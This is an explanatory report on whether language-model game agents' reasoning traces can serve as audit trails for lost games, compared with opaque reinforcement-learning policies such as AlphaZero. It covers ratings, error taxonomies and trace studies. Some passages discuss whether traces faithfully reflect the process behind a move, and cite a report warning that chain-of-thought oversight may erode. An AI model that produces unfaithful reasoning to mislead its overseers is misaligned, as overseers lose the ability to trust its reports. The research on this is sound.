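# Reasoning Traces as a Record of Game Agents' Errors, Compared with Opaque Reinforcement-Learning Policies

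## Two kinds of game-playing agent and the records they leave

A game-playing agent is a program that receives the state of a game, such as the position on a chessboard, and returns a move. One way to build one is to have a neural network play a very large number of games and adjust it to win more often. The trained network outputs a move, usually with some numbers but no words. More recently, researchers have used general-purpose language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to play the same games. A language model usually writes out some reasoning, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it names a move.

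The difference matters most after a loss. Someone who wants to know why a language model lost can read its text and look for the sentence where the reasoning went wrong, which isn't possible with a network that produces no text. How useful the text is depends on whether it actually explains the move, and on how much other methods can reveal about the network without text.

### Learning from results

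A policy is the rule by which an agent turns a game state into a move, or into a probability for each possible move. In the agents discussed here the rule is a neural network, and its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the parameters. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and training changes the parameters so that actions with good consequences become more likely. The quantity to maximise is the expected return, the sum of the rewards still to come, which Wang, Wu and Xu (2025), in *Cogito, Ergo Ludo*, define in the standard way:

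Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ·rₜ₊₂ + γ²·rₜ₊₃ + …

Here t counts the moves, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that lie further off.

In a board game, the reward is typically zero until the game ends, then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the discount factor γ is 1, every move by the losing side has the same return, −1. A blunder on move 31 gets the same return as a sound move on move 6, so the training signal from one game does not identify the mistake. Only averaging over many games distinguishes the two moves.

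AlphaZero is the best-known method of this kind. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues at DeepMind applied it to chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). Its network takes a position and outputs a list **p** with a probability for each move and a win estimate v, which predicts the result on a scale from −1 to +1.

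Before each move, the program runs a tree search over the moves and replies that could follow, rather than playing the move with the highest probability. Each simulation starts at the current position and works down the tree, favouring moves that have a high probability according to the network, that have led to good win estimates so far, and that earlier simulations have seldom visited. When the simulations end, the program counts how often they went through each available move. It turns these counts into proportions, which form a second list of probabilities, **π**, and picks its move from that list.

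The training games come from self-play, in which the same network chooses the moves for both sides, starting from random parameters. After each game the result z (−1, 0 or +1) is known, and training adjusts the parameters θ to reduce this loss:

l = (z − v)² − **π**·log **p** + c‖θ‖²

Suppose, for example, that the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with a win estimate of 0.4. Of 100 simulations, 20 go through A, 70 through B and 10 through C, because the positions after A turn out worse than they first looked. The program plays B and eventually loses, so z is −1. The first term is (−1 − 0.4)² = 1.96, and reducing it lowers the win estimate. The second term is about 1.14. It would be 0.80 if the network's probabilities matched the search's move proportions, so reducing it shifts probability from A to B. The last term only keeps the parameters small, and none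 of the three rewards the network for playing in a way that a person could follow.

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero for 700,000 steps, using 5,000 specialised processors to generate the games. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, then a world-champion chess program, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It beat the shogi champion Elmo by 90 wins to 8, with 2 draws, and an earlier DeepMind Go program by 60 to 40. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) treats AlphaZero as the first program to be both general and strong, since earlier chess and shogi programs relied on knowledge specific to one game.

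### Playing by writing

A language model takes in and produces text, so it needs a program, which developers call a harness, to turn the game into text and the model's text into moves. The largest public example is Kaggle Game Arena, a platform where Google DeepMind and the data-science site Kaggle have language models play each other.

For chess, the harness described in *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) sends the model all the moves so far and the current position in a standard one-line notation. The starting position begins rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8, where slashes separate the rows of the board, lowercase letters are Black's pieces and digits count empty squares. The harness does not list the legal moves. The model writes its reasoning, if any, and then one move. If the move is illegal, the harness reports only that it is invalid and allows up to three more attempts;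 a fourth failure loses the game. If the move is legal, the harness plays it, waits for the opponent's move and builds a new prompt from the resulting position.

Harnesses differ in how much of a model's own past they give it. In Game Arena's chess, the model receives the position and the moves. The independent rating site chessbenchllm also gives the model its previous chain of thought. A reader of the traces therefore needs to know whether a plan the model wrote on move 12 was still in its input on move 13. Game Arena's poker harness supplies the complete history of earlier hands in a 100-hand session and instructs the model to explain each decision with concepts such as pot odds (the price of a call compared with the size of the pot).

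Nearly all the strong language-model players are now reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) dates the start of the reasoning-model era to OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and identifies reinforcement learning as the main method behind it. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or code, and training makes it more likely to write the kind of text that led to correct answers.

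DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, published one such recipe in detail. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), its first version, R1-Zero, learned only from rule-based rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the prescribed markers. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so the developers added a reward for keeping to one language and further rounds of training on examples for the full DeepSeek-R1.

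Both kinds of agent are therefore trained with reinforcement learning. AlphaZero is trained to predict the same result for every position in a lost game. Similarly, as Dionisopoulos and colleagues point out, some common methods for training reasoning models apply one reward to the whole sequence of text, so a false sentence in the middle of a successful answer gets the same credit as the true ones around it.

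A language model does not always leave a reasoning trace. An older OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, played chess at an estimated rating of about 1700 by outputting the next move directly. Here, "language-model agent" means one that writes out its reasoning before it moves, unless stated otherwise. "Learned policy" means a network such as AlphaZero's, which learned from game results and writes nothing.

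### What remains after one move

Game Reasoning Arena is an open-source project for running language models through board and card games. Its guide, *Reasoning Traces Analysis*, shows a record of a move on an empty tic-tac-toe board. The record contains the position, the chosen square (number 4, the centre), the model's name, the time, the turn and a short text that begins "I'll take the center position for strategic advantage." The model adds that the centre gives more control and several chances to win. A reader can check this against the board, and it is correct, since the centre lies on four of the eight winning lines, a corner on three and an edge square on two.

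An AlphaZero-style program given the same empty board would record a probability and a visit count for each of the nine squares, plus one estimate of the game's outcome. That estimate should be close to zero, the value of a draw, because perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

| | Language-model agent | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| State | Position and history as text | Position as arrays of numbers |
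| Before the move | Reasoning trace | Move probabilities and a win estimate; visit counts and the search tree if the program searches |
| Move | One move, plus any rejected illegal attempts | One move |

Both kinds of record exist only if someone saves them. Game Arena stores a snapshot of the game after every turn and includes the model's explanation "where available", so some moves have none. The operator of a searching program has to save the search tree, which is large. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, or nearly five million per move at the match pace of one minute per move.

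The numbers in the right-hand column can be wrong in ways that an outsider can detect. For example, a win estimate of 0.4 in a lost position is an error that can be traced to that position. But the numbers come without reasons, so they don't show which threat or weakness the network missed.

### How strong each kind is in late 2026

Chess players compare strength on the Elo scale, where only the difference between two ratings matters. A player rated d rating points above an opponent is expected to score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the points in their games, which is 64% for a lead of 100 and 91% for a lead of 400.

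Language models have improved quickly on this measure. In August 2025 a Chess.com article, *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?*, judged the models entering the first Game Arena exhibition to be "nowhere near the level of AlphaZero". OpenAI's o3 won that event. The current figures come from Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, who rated 39 models from four companies over ten games and 147,015 matches. Their chess ratings set the weakest model at zero:

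| Model | Chess rating | Tokens per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,648 | 16,255 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1,459 | 11,455 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,437 | 6,684 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,315 | 2,231 |
| o3 | 931 | 19,572 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 7,244 |

The 2025 winner now ranks 17th, and the formula predicts that Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 98% of the points against it. The right-hand column counts tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A chess position and its move list take up little text, so most of those tokens are probably reasoning. A 40-move game at Gemini 4 Carbon's average uses about 650,000 tokens, far more than anyone would read carefully. Using more tokens doesn't guarantee stronger play, since o3 uses almost nine times as many as Claude Fable 5.2 and plays worse.

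The models' strength varies by game. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the combined ranking but comes last of 39 models in one of the board games. In heads-up poker, GPT-6 Astra is first with 439 points, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol with 417, although their margins of error overlap. The poker ratings stop in early October and omit eleven of the models, including Gemini 4 Carbon.

These ratings only compare language models with one another. To compare them with other players, chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* has the models play engines of known strength and estimates what their ratings would be on Lichess, a popular chess site. It puts two models at the level of a good amateur, with GPT-6 Astra at 1996 after 61 games and Gemini 4 Argon at 2124 after only six, though the plausible range for Argon is 1845 to 2403.

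Learned policies play far better than GPT-6 Astra. Dionisopoulos and colleagues cite an April 2026 rating of 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method. Stockfish, which still relies mainly on classical search but uses a neural network to evaluate positions, was rated 3652. Those ratings come from games between engines, so subtracting a Lichess rating from them gives only a rough comparison. Taken at face value, the gap between Leela and Astra implies that Astra would score about one point in 4,000 games. Search explains only part of the gap, since a DeepMind network that picks its move directly from the board, without search, reached 2895 in Lichess's fast games.

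Poker has also had superhuman programs for years. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues cite Libratus, which beat top professionals at the same two-player game that Game Arena uses. The Game Arena ratings do not measure how far the language models are from Libratus's level. In chess, at least, choosing an agent for its readable text means giving up a great deal of playing strength.

### The claim

The argument for accepting that trade is that written reasoning makes failures traceable, while a policy optimised for its win rate leaves no reasoning to read. Wang and colleagues write that deep reinforcement learning encodes knowledge "opaquely within neural network weights", and they offer an agent that reasons in language as the transparent alternative. People who build game platforms often make similar claims for written reasoning. Game Reasoning Arena's guide promises insight into both what models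 decide and "how they arrive at those decisions". Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues use almost the same terms to describe the Reasoning Panel in Game Arena's viewer, which displays the model's explanation beside the board. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, writes that the "thoughts" of Google's Gemini 3 models reveal strategic reasoning about piece mobility, pawn structure and king safety. All of them treat the text as an account of how the model chose its move, but the stored record establishes only that the model produced this text and then this move.

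## What an audit trail has to show

### Logs, explanations and audit trails

An audit trail is a record that lets someone who was not present establish what went wrong, where, and why. A log records what happened. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines an audit log as a "chronological record of system activities", and a game's positions, moves and times fit that definition. An explanation is a reason that someone offers for a decision. A model that writes "I take the centre because it gives more control" has offered an explanation, even if it would have taken the centre anyway.

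Security specialists often use "audit log" and "audit trail" interchangeably. The glossary of the PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for card payments, requires a trail that outsiders can verify and that is sufficient to reconstruct a transaction from beginning to end. For language models, *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale and Suresh, 2026) proposes a tamper-evident ledger that links technical events, such as training runs and deployments, with the approvals behind them. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that sends an email and discloses customer data. Their audit ends in a verdict with five parts: the action, its context, whether it broke a rule, who or what was responsible, and how well the record resists tampering. If the record lacks a field that the verdict needs, the result is "undecidable"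 rather than "no violation".

An audit like this can succeed without any account of how the model reasoned. Nian and colleagues limit it to actions such as database queries and approvals, and leave out the model's internal states. After a lost game, the log already shows who did what, but an auditor still needs to know why the agent chose the losing move. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) comes closer to meeting this need by advising developers to log reasoning traces as well, including rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced decisions.

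### Finding the bad move

In a game with an exact solver or a strong engine, finding the bad move is a calculation. Let Q(s, a) be the value, for the player to move, of playing move a in position s if both sides play as well as possible afterwards, and let a* be the best move available. The move loss is

L(s, a) = Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a)

In this example, the agent plays O in tic-tac-toe and has to move. The squares are numbered from 0 at the top left to 8 at the bottom right.

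```
O X .
. X .
. . .
```

X threatens to complete the middle column at square 7. If O blocks there, best play leads to a draw, with value 0. Every other move loses, with value −1. If the agent plays square 6 instead, its move loss is 0 − (−1) = 1.

When position values are exact, one player's total move loss minus the opponent's equals the value of the starting position minus the final result, both from that player's point of view. Tic-tac-toe starts at 0 and a defeat counts as −1, so the loser's total exceeds the winner's by exactly 1, and every lost game contains at least one bad move by the loser. In Connect Four, however, the side that starts can force a win, so the second player can have a move loss of zero on every turn and still lose without making an error to trace.

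No solver can evaluate most chess positions exactly. Engines estimate their value, and the estimates change as the engine searches deeper, so a small loss measured for a move may be noise.

The calculation needs only the position and the move, so it works just as well for a learned policy. A trace can help only with the next step, explaining why the agent made the bad move.

### From a bad move to a traced error

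A traced error is a bad move linked to a false or invalid statement in the trace, where correcting the statement would have changed the move. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) apply a similar test to the actions of teams of language-model agents that had failed to answer real-world questions. They call a mistake decisive if the team would have succeeded by acting correctly at that step and every later one, with all earlier steps unchanged. If several mistakes pass the test, they choose the earliest.

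In a game, that last rule can give an odd result. Suppose a chess player turns a won position into a drawn one on move 20, then into a lost one on move 35. Correct play from move 20 onwards would have avoided the defeat, so the rule identifies move 20 as the error, while the move loss is 1 for each of the two moves. *DeFA* (2026), a newer method, uses a language model to weigh the candidates by how directly each explains the failure, which would probably favour move 35.

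Without a solver, identifying the decisive step takes people a long time. In Zhang and colleagues' study, three experts spent 84 hours on 184 failed runs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their annotations. The best automatic method, using language models from 2024 and early 2025, found the right step in 14.2% of cases. In a board game, a solver removes most of that work, but it can't connect the move to a sentence in the reasoning trace.

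Suppose that in the tic-tac-toe position the agent wrote, "X has no threat, so I can attack from square 6." If the model plays square 7 when we replace this false statement with the true one, the defeat looks like a traced error. That finding depends on five conditions, any one of which can fail while the others hold.

The record has to be complete and unedited. Suppose the model wrote early in its trace that square 7 already held a piece, but the operator kept only the end. The sentence that remains is false and influenced the move, but a reader will conclude that the model overlooked the opponent's reply when it had misread the board. The record should also include rejected moves, because an attempt to play on an occupied square is direct evidence of a misreading. Nian and colleagues found that current agent tools rarely record retries as such.

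They also grade protection against later edits on four levels:

- none, so that anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed
- additions only
- a chain in which each entry carries a fingerprint of the previous one, so that an edit breaks the links
- digital signatures, which outsiders can check

Game Reasoning Arena keeps its traces in an ordinary database file, and its guide mentions no such protection, so it would rank at the lowest level. Stronger protection doesn't have to slow a game down much. In Nian and colleagues' tests, checking actions before execution and keeping tamper-evident records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

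A reader also has to understand the text. If the model had written the same false claim in a private abbreviation, the claim would still be about the board and changing it would still change the move, but nobody could tell what the model had got wrong. Length can also hide an error, because a reader may never reach the false sentence.

Some sentences in a reasoning trace are readable but impossible to check. "Square 6 feels more active" might well determine the move, and a model given the opposite statement might play elsewhere, but no solver can mark it true or false. Useful statements are specific, such as where each piece stands, which moves are legal, and how the opponent can reply.

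The false statement must also have affected the move. A model may favour square 6 regardless of what its trace says about threats. One test is to delete the sentence and let the model continue. If it still plays square 6, the sentence probably wasn't the cause. Correcting the sentence could change the move even if the false version had no effect, because "X threatens square 7" gives the model information it had missed. This condition is part of the wider question of faithfulness, which is whether a trace reflects the process that produced the move.

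Finally, correcting the false sentence has to change the move, and it may not do so even if the sentence influenced the move. Deleting the sentence might lead the model to look again and play square 7, which would show that the sentence mattered. But given the corrected sentence, the same model might write "X threatens square 7, but my own threat at square 3 comes first" and still play square 6. This second error, about whose turn comes next, would be enough to lose the game.

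Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a single rerun proves little. If a model played square 6 in 90 of 100 runs with the original sentence and in 15 of 100 with the corrected one, the link between the sentence and the move would be clear. If the counts were 90 and 85, the link would be weak.

### Kinds of error

The same losing move can come from quite different mistakes, and each kind calls for a different check.

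| Kind of error | What the model might write before playing square 6 | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Misread board | "Square 7 already holds a piece." | Compare with the stored position |
| Wrong rule | "Only rows and diagonals count." | Compare with the rules |
| Wrong evaluation | "A corner is always worth more than an edge." | Compare the solver's values for squares 6 and 7 |
| Missed reply | "After square 6, X has to block at square 3." | Go through X's legal replies |
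| Sound conclusion not acted on | "I must block at square 7." | Compare the conclusion with the move |

Misread boards and wrong rules are the easiest errors to check because they can be compared with the program that runs the game. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026) tests four models this way on games with formally specified rules. The models have to write out the position after one or more moves and generate the legal actions. A model's evaluation of a position is harder to check unless the game is solved, because the verdict depends on the engine used.

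One mistake often leads to another. A model that misreads square 7 as full will also miss X's reply there, and the useful diagnosis is the earlier mistake. An error is harder to classify when the model reaches a sound conclusion but doesn't act on it, because every sentence in the trace may be true. The reader can see that something failed between the last sentence and the move, but not what, so this isn't a traced error in the strict sense.

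### A published trace from Connect Four

In Connect Four, players drop pieces into seven columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. Cipolina-Kun, Nezhurina and Jitsev (2025), in *Game Reasoning Arena*, the post that announced the project, print a trace by Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, in this position:

```
. . . . . . .
. . . . . . .
. . x . . . .
. o x . . . .
o x o . . . .
x o x . . . .
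```

There are five x's and four o's, so it is o's turn and the model is playing o. It chose column 3, counting from 0. Its reasoning begins "I need to block the opponent's potential win." According to the reasoning, the opponent has two pieces in column 2 and could get three in a row vertically, and column 3 "also" offers a chance of a horizontal threat "while staying defensive".

Cipolina-Kun and colleagues include the trace only to illustrate what their software records. They publish no solver score or assessment of the move, and the interpretation that follows is this report's own.

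The opponent, x, actually has three pieces in column 2, although only the top two are adjacent. A third in a row is possible there but not urgent, because x would need both remaining squares to make four, and o could take the second after x takes the first. More importantly, a piece in column 3 blocks nothing in column 2. The reasoning would still be wrong if the columns were numbered from 1, because "column 2" would then contain only one x.

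The more serious danger is a diagonal that is missing from the model's reasoning trace. The opponent, x, holds the first square of column 0, the second of column 1 and the third of column 2, and needs only the fourth square of column 3 to win. The model, o, plays the first square of column 3, which was empty. If the players then alternate in that column, x gets the second and fourth squares and wins. To prevent this, o has to avoid playing the third square.

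Still, the move may not be bad. It gives o three pieces on a diagonal of its own, which needs only the fourth square of column 0. The model doesn't mention that either. We would need a solver to establish the move loss. If o was already lost, every move has a loss of zero.

The trace meets two of the five conditions, because it is easy to understand and a reader can check its main claims and find the false step in a minute or two. It is unclear whether the record is complete. It contains the position, the text and the move, but its label, "Turn 5", is hard to reconcile with nine pieces on the board, because the project's guide numbers the first move of a game 0. There is no evidence on the two causal conditions, because the post reports no reruns with the false step deleted or corrected. The trace therefore shows bad reasoning but does not establish a traced error. Llama 3's weights are public,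 so anyone could run the missing tests.

The project's automatic analysis wouldn't establish whether the move blocks anything. In the accompanying paper, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues sort traces by vocabulary, with "block" and "prevent" among the signs of blocking. This trace contains "block", so it would fit that category even if the move blocked nothing. The paper also describes scripts that flag hallucinations, but the results it reports are mostly frequencies of these word-based categories.

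### Who can read the trace

Llama 3 8B wrote its reasoning into its answer, where the project could store it. Reasoning models write theirs in a separate text, which their providers usually withhold. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, no setting returns a Claude model's raw chain of thought. Customers can ask for a summary, which a different model writes. Claude Fable 5.2 and other recent models return no summary by default, and several of them may refuse a request to write out their internal reasoning in the reply.

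OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and sends a summary only to customers who ask for one. SpaceXSI's *Reasoning* describes a similar arrangement for Grok 4.7, with encrypted reasoning and readable summaries. Google's developer interface returns "thought summaries" on request. Google Cloud's *Thinking* calls the text visible in Google's Agent Studio the "full thinking process" in one place and summarised in another, so a customer can't be sure what the panel contains. DeepSeek's interface, by contrast, returns the chain of thought itself in a field beside the answer, according to the company's *Thinking Mode*.

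According to AWS's *Extended thinking*, a guide to using Claude through Amazon's cloud, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, but with the later Claude 4 models, customers had to contact their account team to get the full text.

A summary can't meet the completeness condition, however accurate it is. Anthropic promises that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but a false remark about one square may not count as a key idea, and the summarising model could introduce a mistake of its own. Sometimes the summary comes back empty. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a respondent reproduced this fault in models including GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

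Hidden reasoning also prevents customers from directly testing whether a particular sentence in it caused a bad move. Anthropic and OpenAI let customers send encrypted reasoning back so the model can continue from it, but customers can't read that reasoning or correct a sentence in it. They can add a true statement to the prompt, such as "X threatens square 7", and see whether the move changes. That would show what information the model needed, but not which sentence in its reasoning misled it.

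A game platform can still ask for reasoning in the visible answer. Cipolina-Kun and colleagues designed Game Reasoning Arena's prompt to require reasoning before the move, so that the model would not justify a move it had already picked. This precaution is much less effective with a model that reasons in private first, because the model may have picked a move before it writes the visible text.

Developers can run all of these tests because they can read and edit their own models' raw reasoning, but even they may not be able to rely on that reasoning for long. In *Loss of Oversight*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute based partly on 25 expert interviews, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues treat chain-of-thought reasoning as one of five sources of evidence for overseeing AI systems and investigating incidents. They conclude that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode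 without effective intervention.

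## Mistakes found by reading agents' reasoning

Several research groups have read large amounts of output from language models that play or analyse games and named the mistakes they found. Their work is the best evidence that written reasoning helps explain a defeat, because some of these mistakes would be very hard to infer from the moves alone. The studies vary a lot in rigour, and only one of the four main ones counts each kind of mistake or measures whether two readers agree.

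### Losing track of the game

In a text adventure, the player reads a description of the surroundings and types short commands. In *TALES*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran 34 models on 122 such games, with a limit of 100 moves per game. The games ranged from generated cooking and household tasks to Zork and other games written for people. They read transcripts from the nine models that had passed a preliminary test of following a long list of instructions. They also read the reasoning traces of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the highest-scoring reasoning model.

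Claude's traces showed two main faults. The model reasoned from facts about the game that were wrong or out of date, especially late in a game, and it didn't learn from commands that had failed repeatedly. Its reasoning at one move also sometimes contradicted its reasoning at the next. At least some of these contradictions probably occurred because the harness discarded the reasoning after each move, so the model couldn't see its earlier conclusions.

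The traces also mentioned Zork by name many times, so Cui and colleagues suspected that the models had trained on transcripts of people playing it. They would have had little reason to suspect this from the commands alone.

Cui and colleagues sort failures by the missing skill, but concede that the sorting is often ambiguous. In one set of household tasks, an agent can hold only one object at a time, and the game answers every failed command with "Nothing happens". Agents often picked up an object they didn't need, then tried and failed to pick up the one they needed. An agent that does this may not have worked out the one-object rule, or it may not have noticed that the command failed. The commands look the same in both cases, but a trace could show the difference, for instance if the agent wrote that it was now holding both objects.

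The study doesn't count these errors or mention a second person reading the agents' reasoning independently. The reasoning in its opening illustration is invented, as the caption states.

False beliefs about a game are easier to confirm when the rules are formal. For *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026), Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk gave four models the rules of 35 games in a logical language and compared the models' answers with a simulator's. The table shows how often each answer was exactly right, averaged over the games.

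| Model | Position after one move | List of legal moves | Position after five given moves | Five legal moves of its own and the resulting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.6% | 83.9% | 73.4% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.6% | 69.1% | 59.1% | 46.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 80.6% | 71.1% | 38.9% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.3% | 14.1% | 13.3% | 9.6% |

In chess, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the position after one move correctly 85% of the time, but listed every legal move correctly only 15% of the time. A model's account of the board in a trace is less reliable the further ahead it looks, and a claim that no other move is available deserves particular suspicion. Newer models would probably do better.

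Świechowski and colleagues then examined the two Gemini models' errors. The rules of one game, *farmers*, omit the common-sense rule that a player who buys or grows one commodity loses any other kind held before. The models applied the missing rule anyway, even though Gemini 2.5 Pro could identify the omission when asked whether the rules contained mistakes. In small versions of checkers, the models kept redundant facts about the white squares, which the rules drop after the first position. In another game, they proposed diagonal moves that the rules don't allow.

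An experiment with renamed symbols fits the idea that models fill in rules from what they already know. Replacing the names in the rules with unrelated dictionary words lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy after five moves from 73.4% to 52.3%. Replacing them with random strings, which suggest nothing, lowered it only to 64.3%.

Strictly speaking, these are mistakes in the models' answers. The researchers inferred the invented rule from a wrong position rather than from a statement of it. They give examples but no counts.

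Similar mistakes occur in actual play. *LLM CHESS* (2025) describes models that tried to play illegal moves even though their input already listed the legal ones. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) automates error checking for chess commentary. A language model acts as judge and calls small programs that return the piece on a square, list the legal moves or play out a variation. The judge sorts errors into five categories: board comprehension, legality, move evaluation, tactics and everything else. Commentators describe other players' games, but the same programs could check an agent's trace of its own play.

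### Knowing the strategy and losing anyway

The language-based agent in *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* keeps written notes on strategy from one game to the next. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (Guo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) studied it and three other agents that try to learn from experience without retraining. Each agent played 128 games of Four in a Row (Connect Four), of Othello on a six-by-six board, and of CircleCat, in which the player places walls to trap a cat before it reaches the edge.

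The researchers read traces from later games and arranged the failures in four levels, each of which depends on the one below:

1. Simulation: the agent can't work out the position that follows a move.
2. Evaluation: it can't compare where the available moves lead.
3. Proceduralisation: it states a sound principle but doesn't use it to choose a move.
4. Experience integration: it repeats the same kind of mistake after writing notes about it.

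Episode 50 of Four in a Row is an example of the first level. The *Cogito* agent played column 4 and wrote that its piece would land in row 2 and complete a vertical line through rows 2 to 5. The game continued, and the agent lost. The trace is most useful in cases like this, where the false statement is precise, comes directly before the move, and is shown to be false by the rest of the game.

CircleCat is an example of the third level. The same agent's notes recommended blocking exits that several escape routes share. But the agent waited until the cat was one step from the edge before blocking an exit, and the cat left by the next one.

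In episode 50, an Othello game, an agent called ReasoningBank was playing Black and recognised at step 27 that it had only two legal moves. It wrote that it should compare concrete sequences instead of relying on general principles such as control of the centre. It then had no legal move at steps 31 and 33, and lost 12 discs to 24. In the next game, it wrote that the key question was which move would let it keep playing after White's best reply, but it again had no legal move at steps 31 and 33 and lost 11 to 25.

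Guo and colleagues treat the first of these games as a failure of evaluation because, they argue, a proper comparison of the two moves would have revealed the coming passes. But they don't show that the other move would have avoided them. They also use the same game as an example of the fourth level, arguing that forced passes usually result from much earlier decisions. If those decisions had already made the passes unavoidable, the choice at step 27 may not have been a mistake. Searching both moves to the end of the game would settle the question. The researchers scored play in general with a program that searches Othello positions five moves deep, but they report no scores for these two moves.

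They also give no counts for the four levels and no measure of agreement between readers. Their cases still show that a trace can reveal more than the moves do. An observer could tell from the moves that ReasoningBank ran out of options. The trace also shows that the agent could describe the danger and the right way to deal with it, which suggests that more advice about keeping options open would not help. A program that counts the legal moves left after each reply might help.

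### Counting the errors

The only study with proper counts of mistakes deals with games that have hidden rules. In *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues showed models short records of play in altered versions of chess, Texas Hold'em, a dice game and blackjack, and asked them to work out the rules. The models did not play, so each reasoning trace leads to a statement about the rules instead of a move. This makes the study less direct evidence about lost games.

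In one chess record, a piece moved from b1 to i3. The hidden rule was that the piece travels any distance in a straight line and then exactly two squares vertically. The model calculated the straight-line distance between the two squares, about 7.28, and concluded that the piece can reach any square within a distance of about 8.

Two people read each failed trace independently, using shared criteria, and settled their disagreements by discussion. The traces came from DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and Grok 3. Added up over the three models and four games, the failures divide as follows:

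| What went wrong | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model investigated an irrelevant question | 249 | 5.6% |
| It used arithmetic where none applied | 2,223 | 50.0% |
| It generalised from too few examples | 1,027 | 23.1% |
| It invented a rule without evidence | 730 | 16.4% |
| It went wrong only in the final summary | 217 | 4.9% |

Chess accounts for 82% of these failures, so the totals mostly reflect chess. Jin and colleagues group the three middle rows as "solving errors". The last row includes a case in which the model correctly identified a straight move followed by a diagonal step, then stated the rule as a straight move followed by a vertical one. These labels depend on whether the reasoning is right, unlike the word-based categories that Cipolina-Kun and colleagues use.

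Jin and colleagues also offer a mathematical account of how reasoning can make an answer worse. They treat the model's current belief as a point at some distance from the correct answer. If eₖ is the error after step k, then

eₖ = (1 − γₖαₖ)·eₖ₋₁ − γₖεₖ

Here α, between −1 and 1, describes how well the model's question to itself targets what it doesn't yet know. The number γ is how much the model changes its belief in response to its own answer, and ε is random error in that answer.

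If γ is 0.5 and the question is well aimed, with α at 0.8, a step leaves 60% of the previous error. An irrelevant question, with α at 0, leaves all of it, and a misleading one, with α at −0.4, increases it to 120%. A faulty answer adds error through ε, even if the question was good. The third mistake is stopping at the wrong time. Jin and colleagues claim to prove that the expected squared error first falls and then rises as steps are added, so there is a single best length.

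That proof fails in the simplest case. If α, γ and the variance of ε stay constant, each step multiplies the expected squared error by (1 − γα)² and adds γ² times the variance. With γ at 0.5, α at 0.8, a variance of 0.1 and a starting squared error of 1, the error falls at every step, to 0.385, 0.164, 0.084 and eventually a limit of about 0.039. If the error starts below the limit, it rises at every step instead. In neither case is the error lowest at some intermediate length. The formula is therefore a reason to worry about bad questions and bad answers, but not about long reasoning in itself.

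The counts don't depend on the formula, and a further experiment supports them. The researchers wrote three changes to the prompt, each aimed at one group of errors. With the original prompt, DeepSeek-R1 found the six hidden chess rules 13.7% of the time on average. Guidance that steered it away from arithmetic raised this to 36.3%, a template for breaking up the task to 18.1%, and a limit on length to 16.6%. The change aimed at the most common errors helped most, as expected if the readers had diagnosed the errors correctly. This is evidence about the model's errors in general, but it doesn't show that a particular sentence caused a particular wrong answer.

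### Finding the step that lost the game

Someone who finds a false statement in the trace of a lost game still has to show that it affected the result. This is difficult in a long record, partly because early mistakes may not have visible effects until much later. ReasoningBank ran out of moves at step 31, but the discs that caused this may have been on the board for most of the game.

A game can also contain several mistakes that would each have been enough to lose it. Suppose a chess agent gives away its queen on move 20 and walks into checkmate on move 30. Keeping the queen would not have prevented the checkmate, and if the agent had avoided the checkmate, it would probably still have lost because it was a queen down. If a mistake is decisive only when the result would have changed without it, neither mistake counts. Zhang and colleagues' definition avoids this problem by assuming correct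 play from the corrected step onwards, which makes the loss of the queen decisive.

The benchmarks that measure how well people or models can find such mistakes mostly cover web research, programming and office work, not games. Zhang and colleagues test two tasks that are easy to confuse. One is to name the agent in a team that caused the failure, and the other is to name the step. The best method for naming the agent was right in 53.5% of cases, against the 14.2% reported earlier for the step. These are GPT-4o's results on the longer logs, which come from a hand-built team of five agents, when it also knew the correct answer to the team's question:

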